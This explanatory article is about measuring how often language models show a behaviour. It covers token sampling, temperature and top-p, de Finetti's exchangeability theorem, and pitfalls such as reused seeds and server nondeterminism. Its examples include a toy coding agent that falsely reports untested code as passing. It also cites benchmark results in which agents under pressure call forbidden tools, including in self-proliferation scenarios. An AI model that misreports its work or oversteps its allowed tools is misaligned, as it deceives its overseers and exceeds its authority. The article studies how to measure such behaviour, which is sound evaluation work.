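# Whether repeated samples from a language model are exchangeable, and how propensities are estimated from them

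## What a propensity is and how samples are drawn

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given the same text twice, it will usually continue it differently, because it chooses each piece of text partly at random. Safety evaluators therefore send a model the same prompt many times, count the replies that show some behaviour, such as lying about finished work or calling a forbidden tool, and report the share as the model's propensity for that behaviour.

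Estimating the propensity from the count assumes that the replies are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, and that they all share one stable rate. Neither assumption is guaranteed to hold. In the simplest case, with a fixed model and a fixed prompt, the rate is an exact number that anyone with the model's weights could in principle calculate.

### From token probabilities to a completion

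Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each step, the model takes in the prompt and everything it has produced so far, and computes a score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one. The software running the model draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again until it draws a token that marks the end or reaches a length limit.

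To draw a token, the software lays the tokens' probabilities end to end along the interval from 0 to 1, gets a number in that interval from a random number generator, and picks the token whose segment contains it. The generator is a deterministic routine that starts from a seed, so the same seed produces the same numbers. If an evaluator fixes the seed and everything else, every sample will be the same reply (provided the arithmetic is reproducible), and the repeats will give no information about rates. To estimate a rate, the evaluator has to let the seed vary between samples.

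Most systems also reshape the probabilities before the draw. The commonest setting is the temperature $t$, which divides every logit $u_l$ before the softmax:

$$p(l) = \frac{\exp(u_l/t)}{\sum_{l'} \exp(u_{l'}/t)}$$

A temperature below 1 moves probability towards the tokens that were already likely. At $t = 0.5$, for example, the formula is equivalent to squaring each probability and rescaling the results to sum to one. As $t$ approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches one.

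Other settings exclude some tokens entirely. Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ likeliest tokens, sets the probabilities of the rest to zero and rescales. With $k = 1$, as *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2022) notes, this is greedy decoding, which always takes the likeliest next token. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, so the number of tokens kept varies with the context. (This $p$ is unrelated to the rate $p$ below.) Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) introduced top-p sampling in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* to produce better prose. Text they sampled from GPT-2's full distribution became incoherent, and they attributed this to an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens, each improbable on its own but over-represented in the aggregate.

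The tail of the token distribution matters when measuring propensities, because rare behaviour may depend on tokens there. If a behaviour can only begin with a token of probability one in ten thousand, top-p at 0.95 will usually remove that token. The behaviour then has a probability of exactly zero and will not appear in any number of samples, although the same model would occasionally produce it without the cut-off.

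Whatever the settings, the probability of a whole completion is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given everything before it. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) writes this, for a prompt $x_{1:t}$ and a completion that runs to position $T$, as

$$P(x_{t+1:T} \mid x_{1:t}) = \prod_{\tau=t}^{T-1} P(x_{\tau+1} \mid x_{1:\tau})$$

The factors have to be the token probabilities after temperature and truncation are applied, because the software samples from those. The configuration is everything that determines these probabilities: the weights, prompt, system prompt, sampling settings, tools and serving software.

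### A behaviour as an event

To speak of the probability of a behaviour, an evaluator first has to turn it into a yes-or-no question about completions. Some completions show the behaviour and the others do not. Call the ones that do $B$. Under a fixed configuration the behaviour then has the probability

$$p = \sum_{y \in B} P(y \mid \text{configuration})$$

that is, the probabilities of all the completions that count, added up. This is the propensity in the plainest sense of the word. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) has the same quantity under the name "elicitation probability": the probability that a sampled output from a given query shows a given behaviour.

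Defining the boundary of $B$ takes work, because a model can give the same answer in a hundred wordings and a judge, human or automated, has to decide which of them count. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, sorted replies into standard outcomes by hand. They treat this sorting as a part of the measurement that needs its own validation. Two judges who draw the boundary differently are measuring different values of $p$, even on identical samples. If the judge is a language model that samples its verdicts, its randomness also affects $p$.

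For an agent, a model that works in a loop with tools, one sample is one complete run. The product then has extra factors for the environment's responses, and $p$ also averages over any randomness in them.

Nobody computes the sum directly for a real model, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{470}$ possible completions of 100 tokens. But it is sometimes possible to compute part of it. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) does this for the chance that a model reproduces a memorised passage with at most a few edits. For one passage of *The Great Gatsby* and the model Llama 2 7B, a search through likely continuations gave a guaranteed lower bound of about 0.01 on that chance. The bound was 89.4% of the average estimate from 10,000 random samples, and the search took roughly as much computation as drawing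 20 samples. This near agreement between random sampling and a search with no randomness is what one would expect if $p$ is a fact about the configuration and sampling is only a way of estimating it.

### A two-token example

Suppose a coding agent has not run its tests, and someone asks it for the result. For simplicity, suppose its reply is exactly two tokens long. The first token is "Tests" with probability 0.7 or "All" with probability 0.3. After "Tests", the second token is "passed" with probability 0.2 or "skipped" with probability 0.8. After "All", it is "passed" with probability 0.6 or "skipped" with probability 0.4. The behaviour of interest is a false report, meaning any completion that ends in "passed".

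| Completion | False report? | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1, top-p 0.75 | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests passed | yes | 0.14 | 0.050 | 0 | 0 |
| Tests skipped | no | 0.56 | 0.795 | 0.70 | 1 |
| All passed | yes | 0.18 | 0.107 | 0.18 | 0 |
| All skipped | no | 0.12 | 0.048 | 0.12 | 0 |
| **Probability of a false report** | | **0.32** | **0.157** | **0.18** | **0** |

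At temperature 1, "Tests passed" has probability $0.7 \times 0.2 = 0.14$ and "All passed" has probability $0.3 \times 0.6 = 0.18$, so $p = 0.32$ exactly. Halving the temperature roughly halves $p$. Top-p at 0.75 doesn't change the first draw, because the probability of "Tests" is below 0.75, but after "Tests" the token "skipped" reaches the threshold by itself, so "passed" is removed. Greedy decoding gives "Tests skipped" every time. The rate of false reports ranges from zero to nearly a third across the four columns, even though the weights are the same.

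Now suppose the evaluator cannot see these probabilities and has to sample at temperature 1. For the first draw the generator returns 0.83, which lies beyond the 0.7 that belongs to "Tests", so the token is "All". It then returns 0.41, which lies within the 0.6 that belongs to "passed". The first sample is a false report. Say that after ten samples the tally is five of "Tests skipped", three of "All passed" and one each of the other two. Four of the ten are false reports, and the estimate is

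$$\hat p = \frac{4}{10} = 0.4$$

against a true value of 0.32. Ten draws could not have given 0.32 in any case, since they only yield tenths. If the draws are independent, the likeliest count is three, and even that comes up only about 26% of the time. About one evaluator in fifty would see no false report at all and might well write down a propensity of zero. (How wide a margin to put around such an estimate is a matter for confidence intervals.)

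### Capability, propensity, frequency

The 0.4 is the observed frequency in one batch of ten samples, and the next batch will probably give a different value. The 0.32 is the propensity, a property of the configuration that doesn't change between batches. Evaluators often use one word for both, which does little harm with many thousands of samples but more with ten.

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) informally describes capabilities as what the subject can do and propensities as what it tends to do. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the EU's code of practice that covers the most advanced general-purpose models, makes a similar distinction by listing capabilities and propensities separately as sources of risk. Its list of capabilities includes the ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive, while its list of propensities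 includes a tendency to use capabilities in harmful ways, such as to manipulate or deceive.

Capability and propensity call for different evidence. A single sample in which a model writes a working exploit is strong evidence that it can, unless the exploit was a lucky guess, but it shows only that the propensity $p$ is above zero. A tester can also look for a configuration that brings out a capability, using better prompts, more tools and more attempts. To measure a propensity, they have to specify one configuration and keep to it, because a rate found after such a search is the rate for the configuration the search ended on. The toy model has a propensity of zero for false reports under greedy decoding, but changing one setting would show that it can make them.

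### The share of scenarios as a "propensity"

Much of the published work uses "propensity" for something other than the $p$ of a single configuration. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) computes a share of scenarios, although it introduces propensity as "the likelihood of a model to pursue harmful actions if empowered", which sounds like $p$. It combines each of 979 scenarios with six kinds of pressure, such as deadlines or financial losses, for 5,874 tasks. In each task, an agent has two tools that would supposedly finish the job, a safe one and one that its instructions forbid. The safe tool always fails, with an error message that the software picks at random from five. The agent starts without pressure, then receives messages of rising urgency at twelve levels. Each of these thirteen stages has up to twelve turns, so a run can last 156 turns, but it ends early if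 the agent calls the forbidden tool.

A scenario $s$ scores 1 if the agent calls the forbidden tool at any point and 0 otherwise. The PropensityScore is the proportion of scenarios that score 1, which Sehwag and colleagues calculate for each of four risk domains and then average with equal weight. If $p_s$ is the probability that a run of scenario $s$ includes the forbidden call, the score estimates an average of the $p_s$. A score of 50% could come from a model that misbehaves half the time in every scenario, or from one that always misbehaves in half of them and never in the rest, so the score alone doesn't show how likely the model is to misbehave in a particular scenario.

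Sehwag and colleagues ran the whole benchmark three times, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.0% with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. This is good evidence that the average is stable, but it doesn't show whether any single scenario has a rate near 79%. Measuring how rates differ between prompts requires separate methods.

The words "at any point" also matter, because a rate per run can be very different from a rate per turn. An agent with a constant 1% chance of making a forbidden call on each turn would make at least one in 79% of 156-turn runs. A reader who sees only "propensity: 79%" cannot tell which rate it is. Gemini 2.5 Pro's failures did not follow this constant-rate pattern. They came at an average pressure level of 1.1, close to the start, while those of GPT-4o, which scored 46.1%, came at an average of 5.8.

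The scores also varied greatly with the configuration. When Sehwag and colleagues gave the forbidden tool a harmless-sounding name, without changing its function or the warnings about it, o4-mini's score rose from 15.8% to 59.3%. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 3.7% with no pressure and 77.8% with pressure up to the top level. Each score is a propensity under stated conditions rather than the model's one real propensity, so it has to be reported with those conditions.

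In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) object to single scores of this type because they depend on the benchmark's mix of situations and can confuse what a model tends to do with what it is able to do. The second objection is weaker for PropensityBench, since the agent has both tools and using the forbidden one takes no skill. The first does apply. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score was 65.5% in the biosecurity scenarios and 90.5% in those about self-proliferation (an AI system copying itself or gathering resources), so a different balance of domains would have changed its overall score.

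Their own proposal moves further away from frequencies. They treat a propensity as a hidden trait, a position $\theta$ on a scale such as risk aversion, and give each test item a band from $b_l$ to $b_u$ within which a model is likely to succeed. With $\sigma$ for the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, the chance of success is

$$P(\text{success}) = A\,\sigma\big(a(\theta - b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a(b_u - \theta)\big)$$

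where $a$ sets how sharply the chance falls off at the edges and $A$ rescales the peak to 1. A model that is too reckless fails the item, and so does one that is too timid. They then choose the $\theta$ that best fits the model's successes and failures over many items. The result is not a probability of anything, though it implies one for every item whose band somebody has worked out. In what follows, "propensity" means a probability, under a stated configuration or a stated distribution of prompts.

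A reader who sees that a model has a propensity of 12% can ask three questions about that figure. Did all the samples share one rate, or did the rate change while the evaluator was collecting them? Does the rate describe one prompt, a population of prompts, a turn, or a whole run? How close is the estimate likely to be, given the number of samples? The third question gets most of the attention in practice, probably because there is a formula for answering it, but a narrow margin of error is of little use if nobody can tell what the rate describes. The first is the hardest to check from outside. Garcia-Lorite and Merino open a new client with no earlier context for every request and treat the replies as independent, but they concede that nobody can verify this independence for a closed model behind a commercial interface.

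## Exchangeability and de Finetti's theorem

An evaluator who records "four false reports in ten samples" discards the order of the samples. This loses nothing if the order carried no information about the rate, and exchangeability is the mathematical form of that condition. It is weaker than the usual assumption that samples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each has the same distribution and none carries information about another once that distribution is known. In the 1930s, Bruno de Finetti proved that exchangeability is still enough to guarantee a stable underlying rate if the sequence of samples is infinite.

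### What the definition requires

Let $X_i$ be 1 if sample $i$ shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. Gavalakis and Kontoyiannis, in *Information-theoretic de Finetti-style theorems*, call $X_1, \dots, X_n$ exchangeable if, for every permutation $\pi$ of the numbers from 1 to $n$,

$$P(X_1 = x_1, \dots, X_n = x_n) = P(X_{\pi(1)} = x_1, \dots, X_{\pi(n)} = x_n)$$

An infinite sequence is exchangeable if its first $n$ members are exchangeable for every $n$. If 1 marks a false report, for example, the series 100, 010 and 001 must have the same probability. The probability of a series can depend on how many false reports it contains, but not on where they occur.

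The exchangeability condition applies to whole completions. The tokens within a completion are not exchangeable, and *Scaling laws in complex component systems as consequences of heterogeneous sampling* (2026) gives the example that "the cat" is much more probable than "cat the". Successive answers within one conversation may not be exchangeable either, and *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026) applies de Finetti's theorem to a model's successive outputs in one context only if the model's joint distribution over them is exchangeable.

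Exchangeable samples always have the same distribution, because otherwise swapping sample 1 with sample 7 would change something. They need not be independent. Take the coding agent from the two-token example, whose probability of a false report was 0.32 at temperature 1 and 0.157 at temperature 0.5. Suppose a colleague tosses a coin once, sets the temperature accordingly for the whole batch, and doesn't tell the evaluator the result. Before seeing any samples, the evaluator should give a false report a probability of about 0.24. If the first sample is a false report, the higher temperature becomes the likelier one, and the probability for the second sample rises to about 0.27. The samples are therefore dependent, but their order still makes no difference. (No influence passes from one reply to the next. The first reply is evidence about the temperature, and the temperature affects the second.)

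Samples can be independent without being exchangeable. This happens if the colleague runs the first half of the batch at temperature 1 and the second half at 0.5, and the evaluator knows this, since false reports are more likely in the first half. Replies can also have equal chances of being false reports without being exchangeable. If false reports strictly alternate with other replies, and a coin toss decides which kind comes first, each reply has a 50% chance of being a false report, but 101 has probability one half and 110 has probability zero.

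| How the samples arise | Independent? | Identically distributed? | Exchangeable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature known to be 1 throughout | yes | yes | yes |
| One hidden coin toss sets the temperature for the batch | no | yes | yes |
| Temperature 1 for the first half, 0.5 for the second | yes | no | no |
| Strict alternation from a random start | no | yes | no, from three samples on |

Many evaluations use more than one prompt. If an evaluator sends prompt A 500 times and prompt B 500 times, reordering the replies to either prompt doesn't change the joint probability of the results, but swapping a reply to A with a reply to B can change it if the two prompts have different rates. These samples are partially exchangeable, and an extension of de Finetti's theorem gives each prompt its own latent rate.

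### The theorem

The standard reference is de Finetti (1937), in *La prévision*. For yes-or-no outcomes, the theorem is that an infinite sequence is exchangeable if and only if there is a probability distribution $\mu$ on the interval from 0 to 1 such that, for every $n$ and every series of outcomes containing $s$ ones,

$$P(X_1 = x_1, \dots, X_n = x_n) = \int_0^1 \theta^s (1-\theta)^{n-s} \, d\mu(\theta)$$

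The expression inside the integral is the probability of the series if the samples are i.i.d. with rate $\theta$. The integral averages this probability over the possible rates, weighted by $\mu$, so the sequence is a mixture of i.i.d. sequences. With the hidden coin toss, $\mu$ puts half its weight on 0.32 and half on 0.157, and the integral is the average of two terms.

*Exchangeable Random Sequences* (2012) restates the formula as a procedure for picking a distribution at random once and then drawing every sample independently from it. Its example is a coin that is equally likely to be one that lands heads 75% of the time or one that lands heads 25% of the time. Four heads in the first five tosses shift the odds to 27 to 1 in favour of the 75% coin and raise the probability of heads on the next toss from 0.5 to 0.73.

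It is easy to see that every such mixture is exchangeable, because the integrand depends only on $s$ and $n$. What's surprising is the other direction, that there is no other way for an infinite sequence to be exchangeable. The randomly chosen rate, usually written $\Theta$, is also the long-run frequency:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} X_i \to \Theta \quad \text{with probability one}$$

*One Probability, Two Roles* (2026) points out that correct forecasts of the next outcome converge to the same number as the observed frequency. An evaluator who sees four false reports in ten samples, and knows about the coin toss, should be about 83% confident that the temperature is 1 and should forecast the next false report with probability 0.29. With more samples, the forecast will settle at either 0.32 or 0.157, matching the frequency.

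To see why the theorem holds, suppose that exactly $\ell$ of $n$ exchangeable outcomes are ones. All arrangements of those ones are equally likely, so the first $k$ outcomes behave like $k$ balls drawn without replacement from an urn of $n$ balls, $\ell$ of them marked. When $n$ is much larger than $k$, removing a few balls hardly changes the proportion of marked ones, so the draws are nearly independent with rate $\ell/n$. Averaging over the possible values of $\ell$ gives a mixture. In their proof, Gavalakis and Kontoyiannis take $\mu$ to be the distribution of the frequency $\ell/n$ and recover de Finetti's result by letting $n$ grow without limit.

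### Why a finite sequence can fail

Put one white ball and one black ball in an urn and draw both without replacement. White-then-black and black-then-white each have probability one half, so the two draws are exchangeable. Now suppose they were a mixture of i.i.d. draws with some distribution $\mu$ over the probability $\theta$ of white. Two whites never occur, so

$$\int_0^1 \theta^2 \, d\mu(\theta) = 0$$

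which is only possible if $\theta$ is 0 with certainty. Two blacks never occur either, so the integral of $(1-\theta)^2$ is also zero and $\theta$ is 1 with certainty. No $\mu$ can satisfy both.

This sequence cannot be extended to a third draw, because that draw would have to differ from both of the others and there are only two colours. More generally, in a mixture the covariance of any two outcomes equals the variance of $\Theta$, which is never negative. But drawing without replacement makes outcomes negatively correlated, since each white ball taken out leaves fewer for later.

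A short stretch of a much longer exchangeable sequence is nearly a mixture, however. Diaconis and Freedman (1980), in *Finite Exchangeable Sequences*, showed that the distribution of the first $k$ of $n$ exchangeable outcomes lies within a variation distance of

$$\frac{2ck}{n}$$

of some mixture of i.i.d. sequences, where $c$ is the number of possible values of each outcome. For yes-or-no outcomes this is $4k/n$. Variation distance measures how far apart two distributions can be in the probability they give to the same event. If an evaluator draws 10 transcripts without replacement from a store of 10,000 and checks each for a false report, the probability of any pattern of results is within 0.004 of its value under a mixture. If they draw 5,000 of the 10,000, the bound is 2 and therefore useless.

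When there is no limit on the number of possible outcomes, which is closer to the truth for whole completions, the bound becomes $k(k-1)/n$, or 0.009 for 10 transcripts out of 10,000. It has a simple origin. Drawing with replacement differs from drawing without it only if some transcript comes up twice, and with 10 draws there are 45 pairs that could coincide, each with a chance of 1 in 10,000. Diaconis and Freedman also gave examples to show that neither rate, $k/n$ or $k(k-1)/n$, can be improved in general. (The information-theoretic proof by Gavalakis and Kontoyiannis gives a looser bound on the same distance, as they acknowledge, but controls a stricter measure of closeness, the relative entropy.)

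Shuffling samples does not show that they were produced at a stable rate. Vovk (2026), in *Exchangeability and randomness for infinite and finite sequences*, observes that anyone can make a finite data set exchangeable by permuting it at random, and that the result may be very far from i.i.d. Suppose a service produces 500 honest replies, then changes and produces 500 false ones. After shuffling, the 1,000 outcomes are exchangeable, but the service never had a stable rate of 50%, and the shuffle has removed the order that showed the change. The exact tie is still a weak clue, because Vovk calculates that exactly 500 heads in 1,000 independent tosses has a probability of at most about 2.5%, whatever the bias of the coin. To support a claim about a stable rate, exchangeability has to hold for the samples in the order they arrived, and for the ones that would have come next.

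### From "order does not matter" to "there is a propensity"

The theorem is often treated as a licence to talk about a model's underlying rate. Written out in full, the argument needs more than the theorem:

1. A judge sorts every sample into "shows the behaviour" or "does not", by the same standard throughout.
2. For any number of samples, reordering a series of outcomes leaves its probability unchanged.
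3. The evaluator could go on drawing samples indefinitely, and reordering would still make no difference.
4. So, by de Finetti's theorem, the outcomes behave like independent draws at a single rate $\Theta$, which is also their long-run frequency.
5. The configuration alone fixes the value of $\Theta$.
6. So the configuration has a latent propensity, and it is $\Theta$.

The theorem requires an endless supply of observations to exclude cases like the two-ball urn. Nobody ever has an infinite sequence, and the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov thought such sequences had no empirical meaning. Vovk replies that the theorem still applies when observations arrive one at a time with no fixed end, as long as all the potential observations are exchangeable. This describes sampling from a language model rather well, because a model doesn't run out of replies. The requirement is then that the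 replies would stay exchangeable however many times the evaluator sent the prompt to an unchanged system.

The weakest step is probably the claim that the configuration alone fixes $\Theta$, which no theorem about sequences can establish. If a colleague secretly tosses a coin once to set the temperature for all of an evaluator's samples, the samples still meet every condition of the theorem and $\Theta$ exists. But a second evaluator with the same instructions, whose coin lands the other way, will find a different $\Theta$. Temperature is part of the configuration, so strictly speaking the two evaluators have tested different configurations under one name. They could discover this only by learning how the samples were generated.

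There is also the word "probability" in the premise about reordering. Whose probability is it, or what is it a probability of?

### Two readings of the latent rate

For de Finetti, probability was a person's degree of belief. The textbook chapter *The subjective theory* describes how he and the philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed to measure such beliefs through betting. A person names the price, as a fraction of the stake, at which they will bet on an event. They don't yet know whether they will be betting for or against it, so they have no reason to set the price too high or too low. Two reasonable people with the same evidence may name different prices without either being mistaken. De Finetti's slogan for this view was "Probability does not exist". Bayesian Spectacles' *PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST (Part IV)* reprints part of his 1974 preface with annotations.

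On this reading, exchangeability is a judgement the evaluator makes, such as accepting the same price for a bet on 100 as for a bet on 001. The theorem then shows that anyone who makes this judgement about an infinite sequence must bet as if there were an unknown rate, with $\mu$ as their opinion about it. The rate is a way of organising bets on observable outcomes. *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts* (2024) similarly describes the latent parameter as "fictitious", because nobody ever observes it, and as entirely a function of the infinite sequence of observations.

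The philosopher Karl Popper is the best-known defender of the opposite view, which he set out in a 1957 article and again in *The propensity interpretation of probability* (1959). He took probabilities to be physical properties of an experimental arrangement. *Propensity representations of probability* compares these properties to ordinary dispositions, such as the propensity of a substance to dissolve in water. Salt has that propensity even when it is dry, and a model's configuration would likewise have its propensity for false reports even if nobody ever sampled from it.

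A standard complaint about this view is that it explains little. According to *Karl Popper's propensity interpretation of probability*, nobody can say what kind of disposition a propensity is without mentioning probabilities, and Popper's writings differ on what a propensity produces, giving long-run frequencies in some places and single outcomes in others. This difficulty is serious for dice or radioactive atoms but less so for a language model, because the software computes the token probabilities explicitly, and the propensity for a given behaviour follows from them by multiplication and addition. Some of the difficulty remains, because fixing the seed also fixes the reply. The chance comes from how the system picks its seeds, so a physical propensity belongs to the configuration together with a source of random numbers, and one can still ask what makes those numbers random.

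The two readings lead to the same calculations, and for a fixed model there is little reason to choose only one. The false-report rate of 0.32 in the toy example is a fact about the weights and settings, so an evaluator who believes it is 0.1 is wrong. But $\mu$, an evaluator's probability distribution over possible rates before and during the test, is an opinion, and two evaluators can reasonably start with different distributions.

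### Should anyone's beliefs be exchangeable?

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *De Finetti's theorem without symmetries?*, doubts that rational beliefs about an unknown sequence are exchangeable, as de Finetti's theorem requires. Suppose a coin's first 20 flips alternate between heads and tails, starting with heads. Schwarz expects heads next, because he gives some credence to the pattern continuing. He would not expect heads if the same ten heads and ten tails had come in a scrambled order. But if his beliefs were exchangeable, his forecast could depend only on the numbers of heads and tails, so it would be the same in both cases.

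Defenders of de Finetti, among them Brian Skyrms and Richard Jeffrey, have replied that weaker symmetries will do. One is Markov exchangeability, which suits processes where each outcome depends on the one before, and which yields mixtures of Markov chains instead of mixtures of i.i.d. sequences. Schwarz thinks this doesn't go far enough. He is unsure whether an unfamiliar sequence comes from a stable chance process, a Markov process or a deterministic rule, and a belief that mixes all three has none of the proposed symmetries. He suggests a partial repair. With the Markov possibility set aside, one can make a finite list of deterministic patterns and ask what one believes if none of them is true. That belief can still be a mixture of i.i.d. sequences, because a chance process has zero probability of following any listed pattern forever.

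The objection can be answered differently for i.i.d. sampling from a fixed model, because the evaluator knows something about how the replies are generated. Replies can alternate reliably only if something carries information from each reply to the next. If every request opens a fresh context, the model receives exactly the same input each time. Its weights don't change, and the random numbers for one reply are independent of those for the others, so no information passes between replies. An evaluator who is certain of all this should give alternating and Markov patterns no special credence, and should expect the 21st reply to follow the same distribution as the first, even after 20 strict alternations.

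Few evaluators can be that certain, and even a small doubt is enough to bring Schwarz's point back. At a rate of 0.5, any particular series of 20 outcomes has a probability of about one in a million. Suppose the evaluator thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that something in the set-up makes replies alternate, such as requests going by turns to two servers with different versions of the model. After 20 alternating replies, the odds are about 500 to 1 in favour of that explanation. So the reply to Schwarz works for a model whose operation the evaluator controls, but for a model behind a commercial interface it depends on how confident the evaluator is that the contexts are fresh and the system unchanged.

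### When the weights and the sampler are known

Anyone who runs an open-weights model on their own machine doesn't need to infer exchangeability from the outcomes. With the prompt, weights and settings fixed, and independent random numbers for each reply, the joint probability of $n$ completions is

$$P(y_1, \dots, y_n \mid \text{configuration}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(y_i \mid \text{configuration})$$

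The samples are i.i.d. by construction, as long as the arithmetic gives the same probabilities each time. They are therefore exchangeable, because their joint probability is the product of their individual probabilities, which doesn't depend on their order.

De Finetti's mixture is still useful here, but the spread of $\mu$ now represents only the evaluator's ignorance of $p$. If the evaluator had added up the probabilities of all the completions that count, they would know $p$, $\mu$ would put all its weight there, and the integral would reduce to $p^s(1-p)^{n-s}$. Nobody can do that sum for a real model, so $\mu$ remains spread out, and the samples narrow it. The colleague who set the temperature in the coin-toss example knows more than the evaluator and should treat the same samples as independent, and both are reasoning correctly.

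### What one sequence cannot reveal

Suppose the evaluator collects 10,000 samples and finds 3,200 false reports. The temperature was evidently 1, but the evaluator cannot tell from the samples whether it was fixed at 1 in advance or chosen by a coin toss, because a batch at temperature 1 looks the same either way. Collecting another million samples from the same batch would only make the estimate of 0.32 more precise.

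Vovk proves a general version of this for infinite sequences. Suppose a test of the hypothesis that the samples are i.i.d. at some fixed but unknown rate wrongly rejects it at most 5% of the time, whatever the rate is. If the rate is random, the chance of rejection is an average of numbers that are all at most 5%, so it is also at most 5%. Any such test that rejects i.i.d. sampling therefore also rejects exchangeability. Tests can still detect trends and alternation, which violate both.

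A single sequence of yeses and noes also can't show whether the rate variation came from switching between samples. If the colleague had tossed the coin again before every sample, the outcomes would be i.i.d. with a rate of about 0.24, and the sequence would look exactly like one from a model with an unchanging rate of 0.24. The text of the replies might still reveal the switching.

For 3,200 false reports in 10,000 samples, the usual 95% margin of error is about 0.9 percentage points either way. This margin applies to the rate behind that batch and doesn't cover the possibility that the next batch will have a rate of 15.7%. To learn about $\mu$, an evaluator needs several sequences, each with its own draw of the rate. *Optimal transport based theory for latent structured models* (2026) describes this design, with $m$ independent sequences of $N$ exchangeable observations each. Ten batches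 of 1,000 samples, with a new coin toss before each, would include both temperatures with probability 511/512, and the batches' frequencies would then fall into two clearly separate clusters. Hierarchical models estimate $\mu$ from such data.

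## Separate requests to a model that is meant to be fixed

Evaluators who run a model on their own machine can control how each sample arises. Many instead send requests to a company's servers through an application programming interface (API), which takes a model name and a prompt and returns text. Their samples are i.i.d. if five conditions hold:

1. The same weights produce every reply.
2. Every request contains the same prompt and settings, down to the byte.
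3. Every request starts from a fresh context, with no earlier messages or stored memories.
4. The random numbers behind each reply are independent of those behind the others.
5. The arithmetic gives the same token probabilities each time.

When one of these conditions fails, the effect depends on how the disturbance varies. A disturbance that changes at random with every request leaves the samples i.i.d., as with the coin tosses that set the temperature, while one that lasts for a whole batch makes them dependent. If the disturbance follows the time of day or the provider's updates, the order of the samples carries information. Evaluators know when they let samples share a conversation or a workspace, but the other conditions can fail without anyone noticing.

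### Identical requests and independent random numbers

An evaluator should be able to keep the prompt the same, but may still sample from a different configuration than intended if a setting doesn't take effect. Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, audited repeated requests to several providers and stored a cryptographic hash of each request, which shows whether two requests are identical to the byte. They still lost a batch of 100 replies because a setting that should have switched off the model's reasoning mode never reached the provider, and every reply hit the length limit. In four cases, a provider's handling of a setting contradicted the documentation. One service exceeded the requested maximum length 39-fold, and another refused temperature zero and accepted only 0.6.

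Independent random numbers require a new seed for each request. Most serving software no longer lays the token probabilities along an interval, as in the two-token example. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, describe the usual method, the Gumbel-Max trick. After any top-k or top-p filtering, the software adds a random number to each token's logit $u_i$ and takes the token with the highest total:

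$$\text{token} = \arg\max_i \,(u_i + t\,g_i)$$

Here $t$ is the temperature, and the $g_i$ are drawn from a Gumbel distribution, so that each token is chosen with exactly its softmax probability. The seed determines all of the $g_i$.

Karvonen and colleagues use this to check whether a provider is running the model it claims to run. They recompute each token with the provider's seed, and over 98% of the tokens match. They feed in the provider's own text at every step, so a mismatch doesn't carry over to later tokens. Reusing a seed is bad for estimating a rate, however, because two requests with the same prompt and seed will begin with the same words. The replies may diverge later, since in ordinary generation one different token can change the rest of the reply. But if the opening words determine whether the behaviour occurs, as they often do for refusals, the two samples count as one.

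Partial reuse of seeds is harder to spot. Suppose a script starts ten parallel workers with the same initial seed, and each collects 20 samples. The results file has 200 rows but only about 20 separate draws. The estimated rate is right on average, but the usual margin of error is too narrow by a factor of about three. *Agents of Discovery* (2025) notes that OpenAI's API offered no seeding at all. Without seeding, evaluators can't reuse a seed by mistake, but they have to trust the provider's random numbers.

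Stored replies have the same effect as reused seeds. Some testing software, and some gateways that forward API traffic, can save a reply and return it when the same request comes again, to avoid paying twice. An evaluator who forgets to turn this off gets only one draw, however many rows are recorded. When replies are long and the temperature is 1, exact duplicates reveal the fault, because two independent draws would almost never match word for word. Duplicates are normal among single-word replies, so the evaluator can't detect the fault from the text alone.

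### How other users' requests change the arithmetic

At temperature zero the random term in the Gumbel-Max formula disappears, and the software takes the token with the highest logit. The same prompt should then always give the same reply, but on most services it doesn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, explains how the server's workload can change the arithmetic and therefore the text.

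Computers store most numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the result can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1230, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, it first gets 1234, which rounds to 1230, and adding the second 4 gives 1230 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1238, which rounds to 1240.

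A language model's logits are computed from sums of thousands of terms, and on a shared server the order of the additions depends on how busy the server is. The server processes requests that arrive at about the same time together in a batch. With a large batch, each core of the graphics processor (GPU) can compute whole sums for some of the requests. With a small batch, that would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum across several cores and adds the partial results. The same request can therefore get slightly different logits at busy and quiet times. If two tokens are almost tied for the highest logit, that difference can change which one is chosen. Every later token depends on the text so far, so the two replies can diverge completely from that point.

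Thinking Machines Lab rejects, for language models, the common earlier explanation that GPU cores finish in an unpredictable order and add their results as they finish. The same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on a GPU, gave identical results to the last bit, and the operations that compute a model's logits normally add in a fixed order for a given batch size. A server that received exactly the same set of requests again would return exactly the same replies, but each user controls only their own requests, so the load is effectively random to them. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) gives the same explanation for SGLang, a widely used serving program.

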